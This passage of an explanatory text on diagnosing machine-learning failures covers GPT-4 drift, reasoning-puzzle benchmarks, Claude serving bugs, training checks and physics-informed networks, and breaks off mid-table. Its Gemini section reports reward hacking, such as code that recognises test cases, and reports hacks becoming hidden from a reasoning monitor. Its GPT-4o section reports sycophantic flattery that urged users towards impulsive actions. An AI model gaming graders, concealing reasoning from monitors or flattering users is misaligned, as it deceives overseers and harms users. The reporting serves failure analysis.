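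Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, drawn at random between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, since a model that always answered "prime" would score 50% on the new test. The choice of composites may explain the conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30, but about 67% of the composites in Chen and colleagues' range end in an even digit or a 5, which is enough to show they aren't prime. A model that looked only at the last digit, and otherwise answered "prime", would get all the primes and 67% of the composites right. It would score 84% overall, the same as GPT-4 in March, though the match could be a coincidence. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers closely and judged the reasoning mostly sound, with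 some slips in arithmetic.

Their comparison of prompts is more informative. They ran GPT-4 with and without the instruction to think step by step, both on the earlier task and on a second one in which the models counted the "happy" numbers in a short interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.)

| Task | Prompt | March 2023 | June 2023 |
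|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | Step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Prime or composite | Answer only | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Counting happy numbers | Step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Counting happy numbers | Answer only | 27.0% | 32.0% |

When the prompt asked only for an answer, the June version of GPT-4 did somewhat worse on one task and slightly better on the other. Most of the fall in accuracy appears only with the step-by-step prompt, an instruction the June version had largely stopped following. Its average answer about primes shrank from 638 characters to 4. This supports the view that GPT-4's behaviour had changed more than its capability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) add in their slides that slightly different prompts were enough to elicit the capability, but they accept that this doesn't much help someone whose software relied on the old prompt.

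### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Two years later, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. It used four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping coloured checkers and restacking blocks.

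Each model made 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer, and a simulator checked every move. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero in every puzzle. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had fundamental limits in carrying out exact, many-step procedures.

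The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), was largely written by Claude Opus. The Decoder reports that Lawsen meant it as a joke and that it contained many mistakes, but two of its objections are easy to check and hold up. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 discs takes some 41,000 tokens and a solution for 13 takes 82,000, so no model could write out the larger solutions within the limit. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, as it did in the experiment, so the simulator gave every model zero on those versions of the puzzle.

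Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. Nearly all the programs were correct, and each took under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs probably appear in the training data, so a correct one would be weak evidence of reasoning. The two formats test different things, so a low score on one is little evidence of how a model would do on the other.

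In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but stood by the rest. The models had begun to fail Tower of Hanoi at seven or eight discs, and eight discs require 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. In those attempts the first illegal move typically came after 40 or 50 moves. The models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Setting the temperature of one model to zero did not prevent the collapse, so random sampling was not the main cause.

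Lawsen overestimated the number of tokens in a first draft. In the corrected version, Lawsen conceded that most models collapsed well below the limit, and argued instead that they stopped early because they judged the answer too long. This explanation fits answers that break off better than answers with a wrong move at step 40, unless the models stopped reasoning and then wrote out a careless list.

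The scoring rule also made the collapse look more sudden, because a solution counted only if every move was right. A model with a constant 99% chance of getting each move right would solve 73% of puzzles with five discs, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. The scoring rule cannot be the whole explanation, though. One of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was nearly perfect with five discs. If it solved 95% of those puzzles, a constant error rate per move would have let it solve about 66% of the puzzles with eight discs, but it almost always failed those. Its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew.

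Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, ruled out the output limit as an explanation. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the previous one had reached. The model still had trouble at around eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, because they often moved discs back and forth legally without making progress.

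When the same researchers tested River Crossing using only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. Its hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. It also had little difficulty with boats for two, the type of puzzle that Apple's models had failed with three pairs. The better measurement therefore supported Apple's finding about the Tower of Hanoi, at least for models of that period, but mostly contradicted its finding about River Crossing.

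Testers can look for such flaws before blaming the model. Running a known correct answer through the grader is a good start. Anyone who tried this for six pairs would have found that no correct answer exists. Reading a sample of the raw outputs also helps, because the score is zero whether the model made an illegal move, ran out of space or declined to write thousands of lines.

### Replaying the request through each layer

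Even a sound measurement may reflect the serving system more than the model. A reply from a commercial chatbot passes through several layers. The application combines the user's message with the earlier conversation and standing instructions called the system prompt. A router chooses a server, compiled code runs the network on that server's chips, and sampling software picks the tokens. A developer who has saved the full request can send it directly to a lower layer. If the fault then disappears, one of the skipped layers is the likely cause. If the fault appears on one kind of server but not on another that holds the same parameters, the parameters are probably fine.

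In August and September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three faults in its serving system, not in the trained models. The dates below come from Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), and from InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*.

| Fault | Dates | Effect |
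|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August to 4 September, worse from 29 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, 16% of them in the worst hour |
| Output corruption | 25 August to 2 September | A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips caused errors in the choice of tokens |
| Compiler fault | Almost two weeks from late August | Wrong tokens, mainly from Claude Haiku 3.5 |

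The corrupted outputs were the easiest to recognise because some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. According to a summary of Anthropic's technical report, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a user's request went to a wrong server, later ones tended to go there too. As a result, a few users had constant trouble while others had none.

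The compiler fault was the hardest to pin down. To save time, the sampling software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, had a bug that sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on irrelevant details, such as which operations ran just before the method and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so one successful replay would not have shown that the server was working correctly. Engineers isolated the fault in a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors. They then switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower. A workaround from the previous December had accidentally hidden the bug, so restoring the old code would have hidden it again without fixing it.

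Together, the three faults looked like a general decline. Each produced different symptoms on different hardware at a different rate, and InfoQ quotes Anthropic as calling the result "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause." Averages would also have hidden the faults. If a fault raises the failure rate from 10% to 30% on 16% of requests, the overall rate rises only to 13.2%, an increase of about 1.6 standard errors on a test with 500 items per run.

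Willison (2025) quotes two further reasons that Anthropic gave for the delay. Its evaluations had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and a test that grades only the final result does not detect mistakes the model has corrected. The company's privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so they often lacked the exact request needed for a replay. According to the incident log, detailed reports from users helped to identify and isolate the faults. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, but a commenter quoted by InfoQ thought the company should automatically test individual operations, such as the faulty one. That would be a more direct safeguard, because the result wouldn't depend on whether the model later recovers.

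### Undoing recent changes one at a time

A second series of complaints, in March and April 2026, concerned Claude Code, a tool in which Claude reads and edits a programmer's files. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the tool. The company quickly confirmed that requests sent directly to the models through its API, the interface for other companies' software, were unaffected. This ruled out the layers beneath the application as the cause.

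| Change | In effect | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Complaints from users, who preferred the old setting |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Complaints, then more than a week of work to reproduce and confirm it |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Removing lines of the prompt one at a time and retesting |

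Anthropic lowered the effort setting on purpose because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the tool appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits.

The bug came from an attempt to make it cheaper to resume old sessions. If a session had been idle for over an hour, the tool was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, but it kept deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude could still see what it had done but increasingly lacked its reasons for doing it, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also prevented the system from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes explains a seemingly unrelated complaint that some users were reaching their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

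The length limit in the prompt restricted Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final response. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing a decline. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations while removing individual lines from the prompt (ablation). On one evaluation, Claude scored 3% lower with the length limit than without it.

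That figure deserves the same scrutiny as any other small difference. If it means 3 percentage points, it would be hard to distinguish from chance on an evaluation with 500 items, and someone who tries many lines on many evaluations will find some drops by luck. But the drop appeared for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes luck less likely. Testing both models also separated the effect of the prompt from that of the new model. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 on the same day as the length limit, so users who noticed a decline that week could easily have blamed the model.

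A fix for one fault is hard to judge while another is still active. In early April, a programmer might have suspected the effort setting and switched it back to high. Claude would still have been forgetful in any session that had been idle for an hour, so the programmer might have concluded that the setting was not a cause. Similarly, each refit of the slope with two causes closed only part of the gap.

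Undoing changes one at a time can also mislead when the changes interact. Anthropic writes that the length limit did harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. Suppose two new lines are harmless separately but together lower the score by 3 points. Removing either line from the new prompt restores the full score, so that line looks like the only cause, but it looks harmless when added alone to the old prompt. If instead either line is enough to cause the whole drop, removing only one has no effect. Testing all four combinations resolves both cases, but ten changes have 1,024 combinations, which is a good reason to release changes separately.

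Anthropic's internal tests missed the problems for several reasons. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that many employees did not use the public build of the tool. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and it passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One, a change in how the tool displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026) had 11 open and estimated he spent more time in them than in fresh sessions.

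An early partial explanation may also have slowed the search. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company first attributed the complaints to changes it had made deliberately and announced. One of those changes, the lower effort setting, was a cause, but so was the deletion bug.

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, provided the most detailed outside evidence by analysing 6,852 session files. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing it straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. VentureBeat reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, objected that a February update had only hidden the reasoning from view. His objection weakens her estimate of reasoning depth, but not her record of which files Claude read and edited. Her findings match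 the three causes only in part, although InfoQ considers the match close, because she dated the start of the decline to February and the earliest of the three changes came on 4 March. Cherny mentioned another change that, from 9 February, let Opus 4.6 adjust by default how much it reasoned. Nobody has published a test that undoes only that change.

Investigators can also check whether a change that was supposedly reversed is still in place. InfoQ cites a user who reported that instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. Other users found from detailed logs that Claude Code was passing some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. A programmer who blamed Opus for a poor answer on one of those tasks would have been investigating the wrong model.

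## Testing whether training failed

Once developers have confirmed that the network produced the forecast of 40 loaves, they can examine the training run. A run can go badly wrong and still finish normally. The optimiser stops after a fixed number of steps, or when progress becomes very slow, and the software saves the current parameters. It reports no error because it has no record of how small the objective could have become. Cohen and colleagues add that the usual training algorithm for neural networks is not guaranteed to converge.

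Mistakes in the code are easy to miss because the rest of a network can partly make up for them. Suppose a bug keeps the first layer of the bakery's network at its random starting values. The later layers still learn to use the first layer's output, and the typical error falls from 60 loaves to 35. A correct run would have reached 20, but the developers have never seen one. They can start looking for such faults with tests that take minutes, and save the tests that take as long as the original run for last.

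### Checks that take minutes

A classifier's usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. Before training, a network that chooses among ten classes should give each a probability of about 1/10, so its loss should start near −ln(1/10), or about 2.30. For a language model with 100,000 possible tokens, the starting loss should be about 11.5. If a ten-class network starts at 8, it is giving high probability to wrong classes, often because its starting weights are too large. A starting loss of 1 is also suspicious, because the correct answers may have leaked into the inputs or the code may be dividing the total loss by the wrong number of examples.

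Developers also need to know what loss a network could reach without using its inputs. If one class makes up 91% of the examples and the other nine make up 1% each, a network that always outputs those frequencies has a loss of −0.91 ln 0.91 − 0.09 ln 0.01 = 0.50. The loss can therefore fall from 2.30 to 0.50 without the network learning to tell one example from another.

A correct starting loss rules out few faults, since a network given randomly shuffled labels would also start at 2.30. A more demanding check is whether the network can learn to reproduce the labels of about ten examples exactly, with any weight penalties switched off. Even a small network can usually do this. If the loss stays at 2.30, the gradients may not be reaching the weights, or the step size may be far too small. If it settles slightly above zero, some examples may contradict each other. When two of the ten have identical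 inputs but different labels, the loss is lowest if the network gives each label a probability of one half, which leaves an average loss of 2 × ln 2 / 10, or about 0.14.

Networks can memorise wrong labels as easily as right ones, so passing this test shows only that the code can reduce the loss. The bakery's developers could make the test more informative by including the inputs from the surprising evening, with 200 as the outcome. If the network cannot learn to output 200, something in its design or code is keeping the forecast too low. If it can, the design does not force a forecast of 40, and the cause is probably in the data or the full training run.

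### Loss and gradient curves

Most training software records the loss during the run, so developers can inspect the loss curves without extra computation. The curves are most useful when developers also record the loss on held-out data, which the optimiser never uses.

| Training loss | Held-out loss | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High and still falling | High | The run stopped too early |
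| High and flat | High | The optimiser is stuck, the network is too small, or the outcomes are hard to predict |
| Low | High | The network has memorised its examples, or the held-out data come from a different distribution |
| Low | Low | Training succeeded on average, for the objective it was given |

A loss is high or low only in comparison with something, such as the loss of a simple model or of an earlier run.

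The gradient helps to distinguish an unfinished run from one that has stopped making progress, but measurements of it are noisy because optimisers usually estimate it from a small batch of examples at each step. If the gradients of single examples vary with a standard deviation of 10, the average over 100 examples varies by about 1, even at a perfect minimum, so a measured gradient of 0.8 could easily be noise. Averaging over 10,000 examples reduces the noise to 0.1, and a gradient of 0.8 is then good evidence that training was unfinished. A gradient near zero doesn't prove that training succeeded, because the optimiser may have reached a plateau.

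Sudden jumps in the loss, called spikes, are common in large training runs. *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang et al., 2022) reports about 20 of them during the training of Google's largest language model at the time. Each time, the engineers restarted from a copy of the parameters saved about 100 steps before the spike and skipped a few hundred batches of data. To test whether the data alone caused the spikes, they trained on the same batches from a different saved copy, and no spike appeared. The spikes therefore seem to have come from the combination of specific batches and the state of the parameters at that point, so deleting "bad" examples would not have addressed the cause.

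Faulty hardware can damage a training run without causing a spike. Computers store numbers as bits, and a defective chip may occasionally get one wrong. In the standard 32-bit format, changing one bit of 0.5 can turn it into about 1.7 × 10^38, which will probably wreck the run immediately, while changing another turns it into 1.0, which may go unnoticed. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they made such errors. Most of the errors were small, but they could still lead the optimiser to different final weights, and some caused spikes.

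A developer who suspects that a machine is faulty can load saved parameters onto another one, repeat the same training steps and compare the numbers. The software must do its arithmetic in the same order both times, or rounding differences will make two working machines produce different numbers. An exact match is evidence only that those steps ran correctly, since many hardware faults are intermittent.

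### A faulty run that looked like an improvement

Some faults make the curves look better. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers.

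The run was small and not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related wording in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

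A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have seen an apparent fall in hacking of more than half. Suppose the model hacked 1,000 tasks at the start and the 26% rise is in the number of hacks. Unmentioned hacks would then have increased from 112 to about 459, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. The 61% fall is in telltale wording, so much of it may have come from the model using fewer such words about each hack.

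In a comparable run with the reasoning no longer visible, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall.

Such a run may show none of the usual signs of a failed optimiser. The optimiser reduced a quantity that the developers had not meant to penalise, so the fault resembles a method error even though it began as an accident. Developers can check for this mistake by printing each part of the objective beside the text it applies to for a few examples, then recalculating the result by hand. They can also monitor something the penalty does not directly affect, which in this case was the solutions.

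### Scoring a better answer

In *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng describes the optimisation verification test, which distinguishes a failed search from a wrong objective. The test applies to systems that score possible outputs and search for the one with the highest score. A speech recogniser, for instance, cannot score every possible sentence, so it scores only some of them.

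Suppose someone says "ice cream" and the recogniser outputs "I scream". It builds the sentence one word at a time and always picks the most probable next word. The first word is "I" with probability 0.5 and "ice" with probability 0.4, so it picks "I". The developer calculates the score of both sentences under the recogniser's own probabilities. Two possible results are:

| | Score of "I scream" | Score of "ice cream" | Fault |
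|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | The search |
| Case 2 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | The scoring |

In case 1 the correct sentence has the higher score, so the search missed it. A wider search that also kept "ice" as a possible first word would have found it. In case 2 a perfect search would still reject the correct sentence, so the objective is wrong. Ng recommends repeating the comparison on many mistakes. If the search caused 85 out of 100 mistakes, it is the part to improve first.

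The test concerns the search for an output, though, not the search for parameters during training. In case 2 the recogniser's probabilities are wrong, but the cause could be that the optimiser failed or that the developers trained it on the wrong data. The bakery's network calculates 40 in a single pass without searching for an output, so Ng's test does not apply to it directly.

To adapt the test, the developers need a second set of parameters for the same network that gives a better forecast, and they must compare it with the original under the full training objective, including any penalties. Say the original network forecasts 40 for the surprising evening and has an average squared error of 410 on the training data. A second network of the same design forecasts a more plausible 195. If its error on the same data is 380, the first run missed a better solution. If its error is 450, the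 original network does better on the objective, and the developers should check the objective and the data. They should also check whether 195 is the better forecast, since the road outside the shop may have closed.

A lower average error does not prove that poor training caused the forecast of 40. The training data covers 70,000 shop-days, so a mistake of 160 loaves on one shop-day adds only 160² / 70,000, or about 0.37, to the average squared error. Most of a gap of 30 must come from other days. The developers can make the comparison more relevant by looking separately at days with similar inputs. They still need to show that the improvement accounts for the change in this forecast, because almost any large network could be trained a little better.

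Finding a better set of parameters is usually the expensive part. The remaining tests are ways to look for one.

### Training again with other seeds

A seed is the number that determines a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. If five seeds give forecasts of 40, 198, 205, 191 and 202, the run that gave 40 was probably unlucky. If all five give about 40, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the runs could still share a fault in their data, objective, code or optimiser.

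*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Most runs developed similarly, but a few were outliers. Few developers can afford ten full runs of a much larger model, so developers often have to test seeds on smaller versions and hope that the result holds for the full-size model.

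Training runs with different seeds may agree only because they all failed in the same way. *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone* (He and Yuan, 2026) gives an example with physics-informed networks, which learn to solve differential equations. The training objective measures how badly the network violates the equation at selected points, called collocation points, and whether it has the right values at the start and at the edges. It does not compare outputs with recorded outcomes.

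One of their equations describes a reaction in which a quantity grows quickly and then levels off. Its exact solution is known, so He and Yuan could measure each network's relative error. An error of 0 is perfect, and a network that always outputs zero has an error of 1. They counted anything under 0.05 as a success. The five seeds of an ordinary network gave these errors, first with numbers stored to about 7 significant digits (single precision) and then to about 16 (double precision):

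| Precision | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.079 | 0.980 | 0.974 |
| Double | 0.055 | 0.065 | 0.059 | 0.064 | 0.042 |

In single precision, four of the five seeds agree to within 0.006, and all four are almost completely wrong. A different seed changes where the optimiser starts, but most starting points may lead to the same poor solution. If 80% of seeds fail this way, five runs will all fail about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), and a developer would need 11 runs for a 90% chance that at least one avoids that solution. Models trained from different seeds can also agree on test data yet differ on other inputs, which raises a question about the method more than about any single run.

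### Longer runs and other optimisers

Continuing the original run is the simplest way to test whether it stopped too soon. If the bakery's forecast moves from 40 towards 200 as the training loss falls, the run was unfinished. If nothing changes, the network may have reached the best solution nearby, or something may be preventing further progress.

Limited numerical precision can make training stop too early. In single precision, the next number after 1 is about 1 + 1.2 × 10^−7. If the loss is just above 1 and a step would reduce it by 2 × 10^−8, rounding may hide the improvement. A million such steps would reduce the loss by 0.02, but an optimiser that stops when it detects no change would never take them. *FP64 is All You Need* (2025) attributes well-known failures of physics-informed networks to this kind of premature stopping. Their usual optimiser, L-BFGS, has a stopping threshold of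 10^−7, which is finer than single precision can reliably resolve, so the run ends as though it had converged.

He and Yuan tested this explanation on the convection equation, which describes a wave moving at constant speed. Double precision reduced the ordinary network's median error from about 0.90 to 0.08, so precision clearly mattered, but only one of the five seeds got below the 0.05 threshold. Another narrowly missed it at 0.052, so the number of successes is sensitive to the choice of threshold. In a separate set of runs, a stricter stopping rule lowered the median error again and took much more computing time, but did not change the number of successes.

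Trying a different optimiser is a broader test. If it reaches a much lower value of the same objective, the first optimiser failed to find a good solution. If it reaches the same value but the resulting model forecasts 200 instead of 40, the cause is underspecification, and neither run necessarily failed. Choosing an optimiser is partly a modelling choice because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, the randomness in common training algorithms steers them towards certain kinds of solution, even when the objective doesn't explicitly favour those solutions.

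### A problem with a known answer

All these comparisons are easier when developers know the best possible answer, which they can arrange by training on data with a known solution. For example, the bakery's developers could create a second network of the same design with random weights, feed it the real inputs and record its outputs as if they were sales. They could then train a fresh network on these invented records. Because the design can reproduce the records exactly, the lowest possible training error is zero, and any remaining error comes from the training process. If training fails on these records, the developers have a reason to distrust the optimiser, although random weights can also produce an unusually difficult problem. Training that succeeds on them could still fail on real sales, which may be harder to learn.

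Differential equations with known solutions offer ready-made tests of this kind. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, used several, including the convection equation:

```
∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0,     with u = sin(x) at time 0
exact solution:  u = sin(x − βt)
```

The wave keeps its shape and moves at speed β. The researchers trained a network with four layers of 50 units, using at least ten seeds for each case. Ordinary training worked at low speeds but failed at higher ones. They then trained the same network in stages, beginning at a low speed and raising it each time, with each stage starting from the previous stage's final weights.

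| Speed β | Relative error, ordinary training | Relative error, gradual training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.750 | 0.0098 |
| 30 | 0.897 | 0.0202 |
| 40 | 0.961 | 0.0533 |

The gradual runs show that the network was large enough to represent a good solution, which ordinary training had missed. Solving short periods of time one after another was similarly successful for an equation that combines a reaction with diffusion. In one case, this reduced the relative error from 0.96 to 0.017 with the same total number of collocation points.

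Krishnapriyan and colleagues concluded that the objective was too hard to optimise. When they plotted it around the trained weights, it was smooth at β = 1 but irregular at high speeds, where the optimiser got stuck at a high loss. The high loss matters for the diagnosis because if the bad weights had scored as well as the good ones, the optimiser would have worked and the objective would have been at fault.

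Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, argue that this is close to what happens. They trained a wider network at β = 50 with 400 collocation points inside the domain. The training loss fell smoothly, but the loss at 10,000 fresh points stayed high. The violation of the equation dipped at the collocation points and rose between them, so the network had satisfied the equation mainly at the points used in training. Adding an ordinary penalty on large weights removed the failure, even in single precision.

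Andersen and Matsubara also challenged the precision explanation with an equation for vibrating waves. Earlier researchers had solved it in double precision with 10,201 points inside the domain. With only 144 points, double precision failed until Andersen and Matsubara added a penalty for violations that change sharply from place to place. On a third equation, Allen–Cahn, the optimiser stalled in single precision while the training and test losses stayed close together, and double precision fixed the problem. On their account, the convection and wave failures were method errors caused by checking the equations at too few points, while Allen–Cahn was a real training failure.

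Their evidence for memorisation is good, but it does not completely rule out optimiser failure. They describe a training loss of about 0.1 on the convection equation as close to the best possible, though the exact solution has a loss of 0 and their own best method reached about 4 × 10^−11. Their preferred penalty also made optimisation more efficient, so its success does not show whether it fixed memorisation or poor optimisation. Their experiment also differs from the 2021 one, which used a smaller network and lower speeds.

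He and Yuan's results also suggest that memorisation is not the whole explanation. They used a grid of 10,201 points, which should make memorisation much harder, but the ordinary network still failed on the convection equation with all five seeds in single precision. They got better results with a different architecture and an extra term in the objective that requires predictions for overlapping time intervals to agree. Without that term, the new architecture failed every time.

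| Precision, with the extra term | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.011 | 0.0498 | 0.549 | 0.386 | 0.904 |
| Double | 0.006 | 1.287 | 0.005 | 0.168 | 0.026 |

Double precision raised the number of successful runs from two to three. Seed 2 went from failure to success, but seed 1 went from success to failure, so a researcher who tried only one of them would have concluded that double precision either cures the failure or causes it.

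## Testing whether the method was wrong

If the tests of training find no fault, the bakery's developers should next suspect the way they set up the problem. A network can be the best possible solution to the problem as posed and still forecast 40 loaves, in which case longer training would only bring it closer to the wrong answer. The developers chose an objective, the data, the inputs, a class of model and a way to validate the result, and any of these choices may be at fault. Developers usually check a choice by changing it, keeping the others fixed and training again.

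### The objective

The bakery's network minimises the average squared error, so its best forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 150, 200 or 250 loaves. An unsold loaf costs the shop 0.50 euros, and a missed sale costs it 2 euros.

| Loaves baked | Average squared error | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,667 | 41.67 euros |
| 250 | 4,167 | 25.00 euros |

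The forecast that scores better on the objective costs the shop two-thirds more. A hedging network trained on a one-sided reward can have a similar problem. To test an objective, developers can score several possible outputs by the objective and by what they actually want. If the two rankings differ, the objective is wrong for the purpose, and refitting the model on the real costs should change the output.

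The second score must be independent of the objective, which is hard to arrange. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

Developers had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The resulting behaviour depends on the signals and their relative weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed the use of memory and included fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in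 check.

A useful signal can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The preferred answer switches when the weight on user ratings passes one-third. Below that, adding the ratings does no visible harm, so a test at a low weight would not reveal the problem.

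The new version generally did well on the company's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

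Early use and feedback over the following weekend made the problem clear. The company changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. A rollback is good evidence that the update was responsible, but it removes every part of the update at once, so it doesn't show which part caused the problem. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account three days later, it blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone.

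OpenAI does not report retraining the model with only the user ratings left out, so the ratings are the main suspected cause but not an established one. Because the changes may have interacted, such a test should keep the update's other changes and remove only the ratings.

### The data and the inputs

To test whether the month with the broken oven caused the forecast of 40, the developers can retrain the network without that month's records. If the forecast rises to 190, those records are probably the cause. As a control, the developers should also leave out a few other months in turn, because almost any change to its data may change a network's forecast.

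Leaving out every day a shop sold out would make the remaining records understate demand even more, because shops sell out on their busiest days.

Good data can also contain too few examples of the case that matters, such as a financial crisis. Suppose the bakery model's average error is 20 loaves on ordinary days and 150 on public holidays, which make up 1% of days. The average across all days is only 21.3 loaves, so the large holiday error is easy to miss. Developers can calculate the error separately for holidays, then refit the model with more weight on those days.

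Cohen and colleagues warn about models that firms train on one exchange and use on another with slightly different conventions. A firm can test for this problem by leaving a whole exchange out of the training data and checking how well the model predicts it. The bakery can do the same with a whole shop.

A missing input often leaves a pattern in the errors. Suppose the network doesn't know the weather, and forecasts 30 loaves too many on rainy days and 10 too few on dry ones. If it rains on a quarter of days, the average error is zero. Sorting past errors by rainfall reveals the pattern in minutes, without any new training. The developers can then add rainfall as an input and check whether the surprising forecast changes. This check works only for variables that somebody recorded, and developers who sort the errors by a hundred variables will find a few patterns by chance.

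### The model class: recovering a known answer

The bakery's developers tested the optimiser on invented sales records that the network could reproduce exactly. They can test the model class by instead simulating a world with a feature that the model leaves out.

Fock (2026), in *Wrong Operator or Blind Design*, did this with the equation for heat spreading along a bar whose ends stay cold. The temperature u at position x and time t is a sum of waves, each of which fades at a speed set by its own diffusion rate α:

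```
u(x,t)  =  sum over n of   c_n · sin(nπx) · exp(−α_n (nπ)² t)
```

The simulated bar had three waves, with n = 1, 3 and 5 and initial sizes of 1, 0.3 and 0.1. Every model assumed that the waves shared a single rate. When all three had the rate α = 0.01, an ordinary curve fit recovered it to about one part in ten million. Fock then gave the waves rates of 0.010, 0.005 and 0.020 but left the models unchanged. No single rate is right for all three, so Fock measured the error against 0.01, the rate of the largest wave.

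| Estimator | Adjustable numbers | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
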